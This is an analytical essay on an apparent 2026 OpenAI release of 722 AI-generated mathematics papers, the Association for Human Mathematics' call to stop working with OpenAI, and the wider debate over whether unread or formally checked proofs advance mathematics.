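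OpenAI therefore did reject the request that the advisers put first, and its announcement never mentions that request, so "ignoring" is a fair description. The phrase "central premise" reflects the association's own emphasis and is debatable.

The working group then moved from this request to the much larger claim of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". The request was a week old when OpenAI published the manuscripts, so it could hardly have become a norm of science. Wood had also said in September that the field had no established norms for AI output of this kind.

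OpenAI did break some older norms. The advisers expect authors to understand their papers and answer for them, and they added that mathematicians who make major advances regularly give talks and take questions from colleagues. For most of the 722 manuscripts, nobody could do all of this. But the advisers had written special rules for papers that nobody yet understands, and OpenAI followed some of them. The word "total" is therefore wrong, although the association could easily have defended a complaint about serious departures from normal scholarship.

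The working group added that these norms "guarantee that mathematics remains trustworthy". The advisers more modestly called the norms of publication and peer review essential for reliability. Norms cannot guarantee reliability, because conscientious authors and referees also make mistakes. For example, Harald Helfgott's first proof about sums of three primes needed repairs.

### The 700 files and the "demonstration of power"

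The number is right. Palazzolo also gives the figure of 722 papers in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, a newsletter article from the technology news site The Information. After OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, 719 were left. "Files" is a slightly odd word for them, because the repository also contains Lean code and other material, so the total number of files is higher.

The number alone does not show a lack of scholarship, because 700 papers would all be scholarship if each were clear, correct and properly cited. The advisers foresaw that a company might release many results at once. They did not object, but wanted extra documentation. Their request for early publication makes a large release more likely, because a company with hundreds of results can spread them out only by holding some back.

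The association's best argument is that readers cannot properly check 722 papers released on the same day. A specialist can read one difficult paper carefully in a few weeks, and referees can handle a steady flow of them. A company that releases so many at once relies on other people to find out which papers are important, which cite the wrong sources and which contain errors. The working group did not spell this out, but this was probably part of what it meant when it criticized "this publication model".

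"Power" describes OpenAI's position better than it describes the number of files. The company decided which problems to attempt and when to publish, and no outsider could use the model. Money was a smaller part of the advantage. Leech and colleagues' rough estimate is $100 to $1,000 per result, which many university departments could afford, so they could have run similar tests if they had had access to the model. OpenAI would have had the same advantage if it had published only the zeta theorem, though fewer people would have noticed.

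It is less clear whether OpenAI meant to demonstrate this power. It wrote that it wanted to help mathematics advance and to give scientists the best available tools, and it did not repeat the boasts it had made in August. Some observers still saw the release as a contest that OpenAI had won, as in Palazzolo's title. She thought mathematicians were probably feeling the anxiety that software engineers had felt for months. These reactions support the association's description of how the release came across, but they are weak evidence of OpenAI's motive.

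### What the association left out

The working group did not call any particular result false. It could have examined only a few of the papers in one day, and its main complaint does not depend on errors. If mathematics is about human understanding, a correct proof that nobody understands can still be inadequate. OpenAI therefore cannot answer this complaint simply by correcting the papers, as it could a complaint about mistakes.

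The statement never mentions formal proofs, which is harder to excuse. The working group appealed to norms that keep mathematics trustworthy, and formal proofs are direct evidence about whether a result can be trusted. They do not replace understanding, and they covered well under half of the manuscripts. But someone who learned about the release only from the statement would not know that a computer had checked any of it, or why some results deserved much more confidence than others.

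The statement also omits the recommendations that OpenAI did follow, such as keeping a public record of changes and publishing quickly. The association used the advisory group's document as its standard but applied only the opening request. OpenAI had also been selective, emphasizing the advice on publication and leaving out the request.

The working group also left out evidence that would have helped its case. OpenAI had published prompts for only ten proofs and had used its own GitHub page instead of an independent archive. Both facts are easier to verify than a claim about legitimacy, and both show that OpenAI did not fully follow advice it said it had used.

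## The call to stop working with OpenAI

The Association for Human Mathematics ended its 7 October statement by urging mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". It addressed this appeal to all mathematicians, not only the members bound by its pledge. The appeal concerned only OpenAI, though, while the pledge covers every commercial AI company. A mathematician who left OpenAI for Anthropic would therefore have done what the association asked but still been ineligible to join it.

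The association did not set a deadline or collect signatures. It also named no conditions for resuming work with OpenAI, so the company could not expect to end the boycott by publishing all its prompts or opening its model to outsiders. Most mathematicians do not work with OpenAI, so for them the appeal amounts to advice to turn down any offer to do so.

### What work is at stake

The association did not define "work" in the statement. The best guide to its meaning is the list of things the association's members promise not to provide, which ranges from technical labour to publicity. The table applies that list to OpenAI, with a rough judgement of how much losing each kind of help would affect the company.

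| Kind of work | Example | Could OpenAI manage without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Mathematicians on OpenAI's staff, such as Sébastien Bubeck | Not easily, because someone has to choose problems and judge what the model produces |
| Consulting | The advisory group's unpaid advice | Yes, at some cost to its reputation |
| Supplying problems | Telling the company which open questions matter in a field | Mostly, because many of them are already in print |
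| Checking results | The outside mathematicians who verified the unit-distance proof | Partly, because Lean can check a proof but not who had the idea first |
| Publicity | Tao's appearance in a promotional video | Yes |
| Funded programmes | Workshops on understanding results produced by AI | No, if it wants people to understand them |

As with the pledge, paying for ChatGPT or studying the October papers independently is probably not work in this sense.

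### The case for refusing

The association's main reason is that the companies' goals are "not aligned with the mathematical community", as the AHM puts it on its home page. If that is right, a mathematician who helps OpenAI improve its papers is helping it harm mathematics more efficiently.

OpenAI's announcement of the advisory group is some evidence for this view. OpenAI wrote in September that the model's rapid progress had led to internal discussions about how to "prepare and adapt the field". In other words, mathematicians would adapt to a pace set by OpenAI, which had excluded the question of pace from the advisers' remit. Advising OpenAI on those terms may make the change less painful but is unlikely to slow it down.

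Mathematicians also have a selfish reason to refuse, because AI companies can now compete with the people who help them. In September, after the Navier–Stokes affair, Сизов described the fear that a laboratory that notices a promising line of research can spend tens of millions of dollars on its models to finish before the researchers who found it. Mathematicians who expect this will keep their best ideas to themselves, in a subject where people have long discussed unfinished work freely. Refusing to consult protects those ideas only partly, since OpenAI heard about the work of Buckmaster and Alpöge through a rumour rather than from a consultant.

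Jérôme Buzzi raised a more practical objection in a comment on Hairer's essay about joining the advisory group. He noted that the companies could have hired mathematicians, and asked whether mathematicians should put their energy into organizing themselves and understanding "the challenges and opportunities of these new tools". His point supports the appeal, because a professor who spends a week advising OpenAI has a week less for students, journals and hiring committees. But Buzzi was not calling for a boycott, and the association's home page doesn't mention opportunities.

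### The case for talking to the companies

Hairer wrote that essay on 22 September, two weeks before the appeal, so it is not a reply to the association. But his four reasons for joining are still the clearest published case for engagement.

He began with the companies' "abject levels of scholarship" in putting important results on their own websites with little effort at presentation. He argued that mathematicians who refuse to answer when a company asks how to do better can hardly complain about its conduct afterwards, whether or not it asked in good faith. He expected mathematicians to settle among themselves many of the questions AI raises, but saw no sense in an "ostrich" approach to the companies.

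Hairer also said that OpenAI had made an effort to engage, "as belated and minimal as it is", and that turning it down without even trying would give the company an easy chance to portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". Finally, he said he would be a hypocrite to refuse after signing the Severe Misalignment statement.

The argument about complaints is strongest for a first conversation. By 7 October the advisory group had published its answer, and OpenAI could have followed the recommendations even if all nine advisers had resigned that day. By resigning, they would mainly have lost the chance to object to the next release before it happened.

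OpenAI can benefit from publicity whether mathematicians agree to work with it or refuse. It can describe those who refuse as luddites, and it can mention its collaborators near the top of an announcement, as it did on 6 October.

Working with OpenAI seems to have achieved something, since the company followed some of the recommendations within a week. But it might have done some of this anyway, and it rejected the request to stop testing, which was probably the biggest sacrifice the advisers had asked for.

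The association and AGMAI have similar goals. The association's appeal ends with a call to return to "a vision of science that centers human understanding", and AGMAI writes on its website that it wants to support "deep human understanding of mathematics". But the association doubts that companies with other goals will use AGMAI's advice to support that understanding.

### The boycott of Elsevier

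The association's home page calls for "large-scale coordination" in addition to individual action, so the association wants to have a practical effect as well as a clear conscience. Mathematicians have coordinated a boycott before, and Timothy Gowers, who started it, is now one of the association's nine advisers.

On 21 January 2012 Gowers wrote on his blog that he would have nothing more to do with journals owned by Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers. He suggested a website where others could say the same, and within days a reader, Tyler Neylon, had built one called The Cost of Knowledge. Signers gave their names and chose which of three things they would refuse to do for Elsevier's journals: publish papers in them, referee, or do editorial work. They would refuse unless Elsevier radically changed how it operated.

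The signers objected to high prices and to bundling, in which libraries bought large packages of journals, including many they did not want. They also objected to Elsevier's support for bills in the US Congress. One of these, the Research Works Act, would have stopped federal agencies from requiring free public access to papers on research they had funded.

Elsevier withdrew its support for that bill on 27 February, 37 days after Gowers's post, and the sponsors dropped the bill the same day. Elsevier also cut the prices of some mathematics journals and made older papers in several of them free to read, but it kept selling bundles.

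About 16,000 researchers had signed by 2016, when Tom Heyman, Pieter Moors and Gert Storms of the University of Leuven published a study of whether signatories had kept their word. They estimated that 38% of those who had promised not to publish with Elsevier had since published with it, and that only about 5,000 researchers were still clearly boycotting it. By then few new people were signing.

The boycott of Elsevier won a political concession and some cheaper journals, but it did not change the company's business much, even though Elsevier was unusually vulnerable to a boycott. Academics write its papers, referee them and edit many of its journals, mostly without pay from the publisher. Each academic who refuses takes away a little of what Elsevier sells, and if all of them refused, it would have no new papers to sell.

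OpenAI depends on mathematicians much less than Elsevier does. Nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a model that had learned from published work, and mathematicians can't take that work back by refusing to work with the company now. OpenAI does need a small number of very good mathematicians on its staff. It would notice if many of them left, but they also have the most to lose, because they would give up their salaries. Boycotting Elsevier in 2012 required a much smaller sacrifice, since mathematicians could send their papers elsewhere, yet 38% of those who promised to avoid Elsevier went back on their promise.

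OpenAI also needs mathematicians to read its papers, or its results will be of no use to mathematics. The Fields medallists had argued in September that ideas last only when people take them up and teach them. In principle, mathematicians could therefore put more pressure on OpenAI by ignoring its papers than by declining to consult for it. The association did not ask for this, and few would have agreed, because a number theorist who ignored the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function would harm their own research more than OpenAI.

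The 2012 signers also had the advantage that Elsevier knew what they wanted and could drop its support for the Research Works Act without losing much. The association could have set a condition too, and the obvious one was the advisers' request that OpenAI stop testing internal models on advanced problems. But the association cited that request only as evidence of OpenAI's bad conduct.

### What happened after 7 October

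Local criticism of OpenAI had worked at least once before the association announced itself. Сизов reports that on 10 September OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology after researchers there criticized the company. Their criticism concerned a particular event, so OpenAI could satisfy them by withdrawing from it.

No known resignation from OpenAI, cancelled consultancy or refused grant can be traced to the October appeal. This is weak evidence that there were none, because people who turn down a consulting offer seldom announce it. The association publishes a list of its members but not of people who have stopped working with OpenAI. Its membership grew by a quarter in the two weeks after the appeal, but this does not show how many people stopped working with the company, since new members may never have worked with it.

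Actu Alt Plus saw money as OpenAI's most visible response to its critics. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a private American funder of mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians cope with the rise of AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation will jointly provide the $15 million in money and resources. OpenAI's share is $5 million, and the partners did not specify how they would divide the rest. Researchers will be able to apply to the foundation for support for workshops, conferences and other activities to assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. OpenAI and Anthropic will also offer AI tools and computing power to researchers the foundation supports.

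Several journalists connected OpenAI's donation with the criticism. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) used the association's sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" as its summary line. In the Swedish report *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker* ("OpenAI is trying to appease angry mathematicians"), Stenlund (2026) cited the criticism over Navier–Stokes as a reason for the donation.

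The association's statement is unlikely to have prompted the joint programme. OpenAI had promised to pay for workshops and conferences on 6 October, the day before the statement, and the three organizations would probably have needed more than eight days to agree on a programme. The advisers' recommendations are a likelier influence, since the advisers wanted an existing nonprofit to choose the projects and the foundation will do that.

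The three partners are putting about $15 million into the whole programme, a small sum by the industry's standards. OpenAI's representatives had said in September that a single proof effort like the one on Navier–Stokes would have cost a customer $15 million.

It is unclear whether someone who follows the appeal may apply for a grant. The foundation makes the awards, so a grantee need not deal with OpenAI. But OpenAI provides a third of the total and will get some good publicity from a successful workshop, and the tools on offer belong to the companies. In its founding announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics dismissed the hope that corporate AI would "level the playing field", so it probably has little sympathy for free access as a reason to take part. Actu Alt Plus suggested watching how many researchers join the programme. That would be a better test of the appeal than the association's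 membership, since people who could use a grant would have to forgo it to follow the appeal.

The association's next statement, on 20 November, was about Anthropic, which it had not named in the October appeal. Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code, without a paper to explain it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the code runs to millions of lines. Alpöge first claimed that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the real figure was 60,000.

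The association objected that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. A day later, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, and the organization that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof. This answers the doubt about correctness but not the complaint that nobody understands the proof. Alpöge hardly disputed that complaint, writing, "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway".

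Landymore also mentions a mathematician who had spent over a decade on a separate solution and had to release it early because of Anthropic's announcement. Buckmaster had rushed out his results in September for a similar reason. A boycott of OpenAI alone could not have prevented this, since the pressure came from a rival company.

The Association for Human Mathematics, however, urged mathematicians to make their research "free from dependence on AI models and their corporate owners" rather than telling them to leave Anthropic. This goes further than the October appeal and even the required pledges, which allow members to use models in research. It is also harder to act on. A consultant can resign from OpenAI, but it is much less clear what a mathematician who uses a chatbot to look up references should do, or when the profession as a whole would count as independent.

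OpenAI continued, as it had said it would. On 4 December it again published an internal model's work on a famous open problem, in six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. This was two months after the association's appeal and nearly ten weeks after the advisers had asked OpenAI to stop such tests.

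## Who decides what advances mathematics

The association's statement conflates three kinds of authority: choosing which problems people work on, setting the terms of publication, and judging whether a result is progress. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" is about the choice of problems. The call for scepticism about "this publication model" is about publication, and the refusal to accept that the release "advances our subject" is a judgement about progress.

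Having one kind of authority over mathematics doesn't bring the others. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted three preprints that proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, and never sent them to a journal. He could choose the problem and how to publish, but he couldn't settle alone whether the proof was correct. Other mathematicians wrote long accounts that checked the argument and filled in its details. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) includes this episode in a history of how mathematicians accept proofs. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works on mathematics with AI, writes as an outsider to the profession.

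### How five texts divide the authority

| | Choosing problems | Terms of publication | Judging progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Mathematicians, each free to set their own direction | Peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books | Experts, by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance |
| Severe Misalignment statement | Mathematicians pose problems, and companies harm the subject by using them as a benchmark | No rules, but enough time for a proper write-up and citations | Mathematicians, by the understanding a solution brings |
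| AGMAI's recommendations | Companies should keep proprietary models off advanced problems, or else explain their choices | Companies publish quickly, on terms written by mathematicians | Left open, though mathematicians lead the work of understanding |
| OpenAI's announcement | OpenAI | OpenAI, after taking advice | OpenAI calls the results progress and hopes others will build on them |
| The association's statement | Mathematicians, who "did not ask" | The "norms of scientific research", without details | Mathematicians, by their own "vision of progress" |

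The Leiden working group wanted mathematicians to shape the direction of research autonomously. That means they can choose their own questions, but it doesn't let anyone veto what other people try. The association can count the lack of a request against OpenAI only if mathematicians have something closer to a veto.

The association appeals to publication norms that have changed a good deal. According to Fukui, the Royal Society began to commission written referee reports only in the 1830s, and the journal *Nature* did not require them for every paper until 1973. A way of publishing is not wrong just because it is new, so the association has to explain what is wrong with OpenAI's.

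Fukui also separates five questions that an editor implicitly asks a referee: whether the argument is free of gaps, whether it proves what the author claims, whether the result matters, whether other people can understand it, and who deserves credit. A proof checker such as Lean completely settles the first question. It helps with the second if experts have agreed on the formal statement, but it can't help with the other three.

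OpenAI can therefore establish that a theorem is true without mathematicians' approval, but it needs their approval to establish that the theorem matters. For a famous problem, mathematicians have usually already decided that it does. As Fukui remarks, nobody needs a referee to tell them that the Riemann hypothesis matters. When OpenAI announces progress on such a problem, it relies on a judgement mathematicians made long before the company existed, so it is awkward for them to reply that the solution is not progress.

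### The statement as an argument

The association did not set out its reasoning step by step. A fair reconstruction is:

1. Mathematicians' own vision of progress settles what counts as an advance in mathematics.
2. In that vision, mathematics advances when people understand more of it.
3. OpenAI's release does not increase what people understand.
4. The release therefore does not advance mathematics.

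The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. Steps 2 and 3 are partly guesses based on the association's closing call for a science that "centers human understanding".

The list leaves out the complaint that mathematicians did not ask for the work, because the conclusion doesn't need it. Plenty of great mathematics was done without anyone asking for it. In the 1970s, the American topologist William Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional space can be divided into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries. He recalled in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the idea went against 30 years of trends in topology and took people by surprise. The conjecture transformed the subject, and Perelman's preprints proved it along with the Poincaré conjecture. The complaint therefore belongs to a separate argument about whether OpenAI was entitled to take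 on these problems.

### Are open problems an invitation?

Hardly anyone commissions research in pure mathematics, but mathematicians do publish lists of problems they want solved, sometimes with a reward. Gans pointed out that mathematicians decided the Millennium problems should have more attention and put $1 million on each. Paul Erdős, who posed the unit-distance problem, offered $10 or $25 for some of his questions and thousands for a few that he thought especially important or difficult. Since his death, a foundation in Iowa has promised to honour the offers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. When a problem carries a cash prize, it is hard to object that nobody asked for a solution.

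The best reply is that people often pose a problem for the value of working on it. The medallists wrote that they often suggest problems to students "with the core intention of developing skills". A supervisor who gives a student such a problem would not want somebody else to supply the solution the next day. Gowers got more from failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem as a boy than he would have got from reading a proof.

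Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems is a good test of this reply, because Bloom wrote down its purpose. Bloom, a number theorist now at the University of Manchester, started it in early 2023 for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which problems were still open. He hoped that modern techniques unknown to Erdős could "clear up many of these more obscure problems" and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that showed the limits of current knowledge.

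Bloom wanted many solutions, but mainly to find out which problems resist everything mathematicians know. AI can help with that. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran the Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. It solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more, which is the kind of clearing up Bloom had in mind. Once models start to solve the most resistant problems too, people will learn more from the remaining ones about the limits of the models than about their own.

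In August 2025 Bloom added a comments section to the site, and a community he had not planned formed around it. One member was Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer support company and had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics ten years earlier. In autumn 2025 he posted progress on a problem about square-free numbers, which have no repeated prime factor (30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is square-free, but 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 is not). Terence Tao claimed in a comment to have found a flaw, but van Doorn quickly persuaded him that there was none, and the two went on to collaborate.

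Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta that AI companies also realized such a list "could effectively be a benchmark". A second DeepMind team reported in May that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems at a few hundred dollars each. OpenAI wrote in August that it evaluates its models on open research problems during development. A company that uses a problem this way only needs to know whether the model solved it.

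These uses conflict, though not always. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has given up on them because, now that AI solves them, "there is no point anymore". Van Doorn is still enjoying himself. He says that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers, but that his final proofs are simpler and more general than the ones ChatGPT gives him. People now write to him with ideas and invite him to collaborate.

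The reply therefore supports less than the association wants. Companies can spoil a problem for the people who posed it, and faster than any human rival can, since a person who solves one problem leaves hundreds for others, while OpenAI tried about 4,000. That is a reason to ask the people in a field before testing a model on its problems, but it does not show that OpenAI had no right to do what it did. Bloom put his list on a public website. His stated purpose, the closest anyone has come to specifying what the problems are for, included getting many of them out of the way.

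### More theorems or more understanding

Step 2 of the argument is close to the view Thurston defended in his 1994 essay. The year before, the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn had proposed that mathematicians clearly label speculative work to keep it apart from proved results. They cited Thurston's own work on three-dimensional spaces as a cautionary example, describing it as "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints".

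Thurston answered by questioning the assumption that progress in mathematics consists of proving theorems. He thought the measure of success was whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". His main example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to go through more cases than anyone could check by hand. Thurston believed the argument that followed came from people's desire to understand why four colours were enough, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was right. He compared these people to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't really want a list.

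To show what he meant by understanding, Thurston listed ways to think about the derivative of a function: the slope of a tangent, a rate of change, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what one sees by zooming in with a microscope of higher and higher power. He warned that the differences between them start to disappear when someone translates them into precise formal definitions. On this account, someone can read a flawless Lean file without understanding the mathematics any better, because Lean requires only the definition.

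Thurston's most relevant story for the October release is about his own early work. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston insisted that many interesting and approachable questions remained. He blamed his papers, which were very hard to learn from because they relied on background that few readers shared. He also thought newcomers wanted to prove theorems of their own, as well as gain the understanding that comes from finding them.

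Thurston's recollection is better evidence for the association's worry than anything in its statement, because the theorems were correct and important and mathematicians still left the field. OpenAI published hundreds of results at once, many of them hard to read, and could have the same effect on several fields. But this is one man's recollection of one subject, and it applies as much to hard-to-read papers by a brilliant human as to those by a model. Thurston took a different approach with three-dimensional spaces, sending his notes to about 1,200 people and giving many talks. Readers told him that the notes were inspiring but that their seminar had spent three weeks on a single step.

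In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn admired Thurston's essay but thought it was incomplete. They wrote that understanding has many levels and that Thurston had described the kind a teacher wants for students, which is usually not enough for active use. They argued that rigorous papers are a poor introduction to a subject but give "the final edge to mastery". Such papers also establish what is reliable, supply techniques for other problems, and contain clues to unsuspected phenomena. Jaffe and Quinn thought Thurston could learn through conversation because he was exceptionally gifted and well connected. Most mathematicians rely on the literature, as do people far from the main centres and those in later generations.

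The two sides also disagreed about Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in June 1993. Thurston noted that experts came to believe the proof because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that the details were still inconclusive in December, so the written proof was what counted. Both sides had a point, since a referee's questions had exposed a real gap, but Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later.

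Quoting Thurston against OpenAI needs some care. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says people often forget that he was defending his own work against a demand for more rigour. Neither he nor those demanding it were thinking of proofs that their own authors did not understand. Thurston called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, but he expected computers to make them a normal part of mathematicians' work before long.

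Still, the exchange shows that the association's "particular vision of progress" was one of at least two that respected mathematicians held 30 years ago. Jaffe and Quinn count a reliable written proof as a contribution because someone can use it later, while Thurston considers theorems "wasted if nobody else learns them". The October papers with complete formal proofs do well by the first standard but did badly by the second on the day they appeared, and any paper that no computer had checked and nobody had understood met neither standard.

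### What a correct but unread proof adds

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, who wrote on the day of the release that "if a human did this", the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function would earn "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Kontorovich, judging as a mathematician and by the profession's highest award, reached the opposite verdict from the association.

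The "if" matters, however, because a human who proved that theorem would understand it, give talks about it and probably have ideas about what to try next, and a committee that awards a medal expects all of this. Kontorovich's remark is strong evidence of how much mathematicians value the theorem, but weaker evidence that they would value it equally if nobody could explain it.

Some of a proof's value doesn't depend on anyone understanding it. Number theorists have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and a proof of the hypothesis would make all of them unconditional theorems, even if nobody read it. The October theorem's improved error bound for counting primes is useful in the same way. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind had this sort of benefit in mind when he wrote on Proofs and Prompts that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury".

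For other theorems, the answer alone is worth much less. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have had the answer, but not the ideas that "actually made the proof important". Few results depend on the theorem itself, whereas the link Wiles established between two distant kinds of mathematical object has been useful ever since. An opaque proof might even have done harm if people had stopped looking for a better one. People don't always stop, though, and mathematicians are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours are enough.

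The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a test case for this debate. Levent Alpöge had released it as Lean code without a paper, and he admitted in a four-page note that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Five days later, someone posted a rewritten version with a compact edition about 150 times shorter. A 265-page guide for human readers followed. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not itself prove. Three mathematicians proposed an open online collaboration to write a proof that people can read.

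Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt". A theorem can be proved without closing that gap, but the method is no use on the next problem until somebody understands why it worked on this one. Fukui adds that the profession barely rewards the people who explain why.

The unit-distance result from May shows what can happen when people explain a model's proof quickly. Nine mathematicians contributed to a paper that explained the proof and simplified the argument. Bloom and three others then used related techniques on another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how many different sums and products can be formed from pairs of numbers in a set of n numbers. The numbers from 1 to n give only 2n − 1 different sums but a great many products, while the reverse is true of the first n powers of 2. Erdős conjectured that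 every set must give a great many of one or the other. Bloom and his colleagues found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than expected. The question is still open for whole numbers.

An unread proof can therefore advance mathematics later, by both Thurston's standard and Jaffe and Quinn's. This weakens step 3 of the association's argument. On 7 October, nobody had learned anything from most of the 722 papers because hardly anyone had read them, but the same would have been true of 722 papers by humans. The association had grounds to say it was too early to tell whether the release advanced mathematics, but it went further and rejected the idea. OpenAI had just as little basis for calling the whole collection "this progress" the day before.

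A more serious version of step 3 is that the release will leave people understanding less in the long run, because students will avoid fields where a model has already solved many of the problems. That would refute OpenAI's claim even if every paper were correct and someone eventually explained them all. Other mathematicians could test this prediction in a few years by counting the students who enter those fields.

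### Who speaks for mathematicians?

The association, which had about 800 members at the time, wrote that "mathematicians" had not asked for the work and have a particular vision of progress. It needed no mandate to make the first claim, because the claim's truth does not depend on the association's size, but the second describes what a whole profession thinks.

Support for the general idea that understanding is the point of mathematics extends far beyond the association's members. Thousands of people have signed the medallists' text, which makes understanding the primary goal, or the Leiden Declaration, which lists it among the values of mathematics and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. But both texts are milder than the association's statement, and signing them did not mean agreeing that a collection of papers published in October was worthless to the subject or that colleagues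 should leave OpenAI. In the union's endorsement, its vice-president, Ulrike Tillmann, who also belongs to the advisory group, wrote that AI "opens new and exciting opportunities".

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, a 2026 Fields medallist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August that "in terms of what the community of mathematicians wants, there's not consensus". He had just announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety, so he had a stake in the matter. But the disagreements among Gowers, Kontorovich and the association's own members support his claim.

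A small group may still claim to act in the interests of a large one. Hairer said the advisory group aimed to represent "the interests of the mathematical community" as well as its nine members could, and conceded that they might do a terrible job. The association could say something similar and let outsiders judge its reasons, since eight hundred people may well be right about what is bad for mathematics, just as nine may. Instead, it presented a vision of progress as though mathematicians had already agreed on it.

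Thurston half-seriously defined mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics", a definition that does not depend on membership in any of these groups. By that test, van Doorn is a mathematician when he turns a chatbot's proof into one that other people can follow, even though he works in customer support. Because the definition covers only humans, it excludes OpenAI's model no matter what the model proves.

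Mathematicians at the start of their careers have the most at stake, because graduate students and postdocs are still competing for the secure jobs that the medallists and advisers already have. The Leiden Declaration warns that AI's threats to mathematics often affect students and early-career mathematicians most.

A postdoc might think the zeta theorem is a triumph and also that it has ruined her prospects. If young mathematicians leave because they see no future in the subject, fewer people will study the 722 papers, and by Thurston's standard the papers will be worth less.
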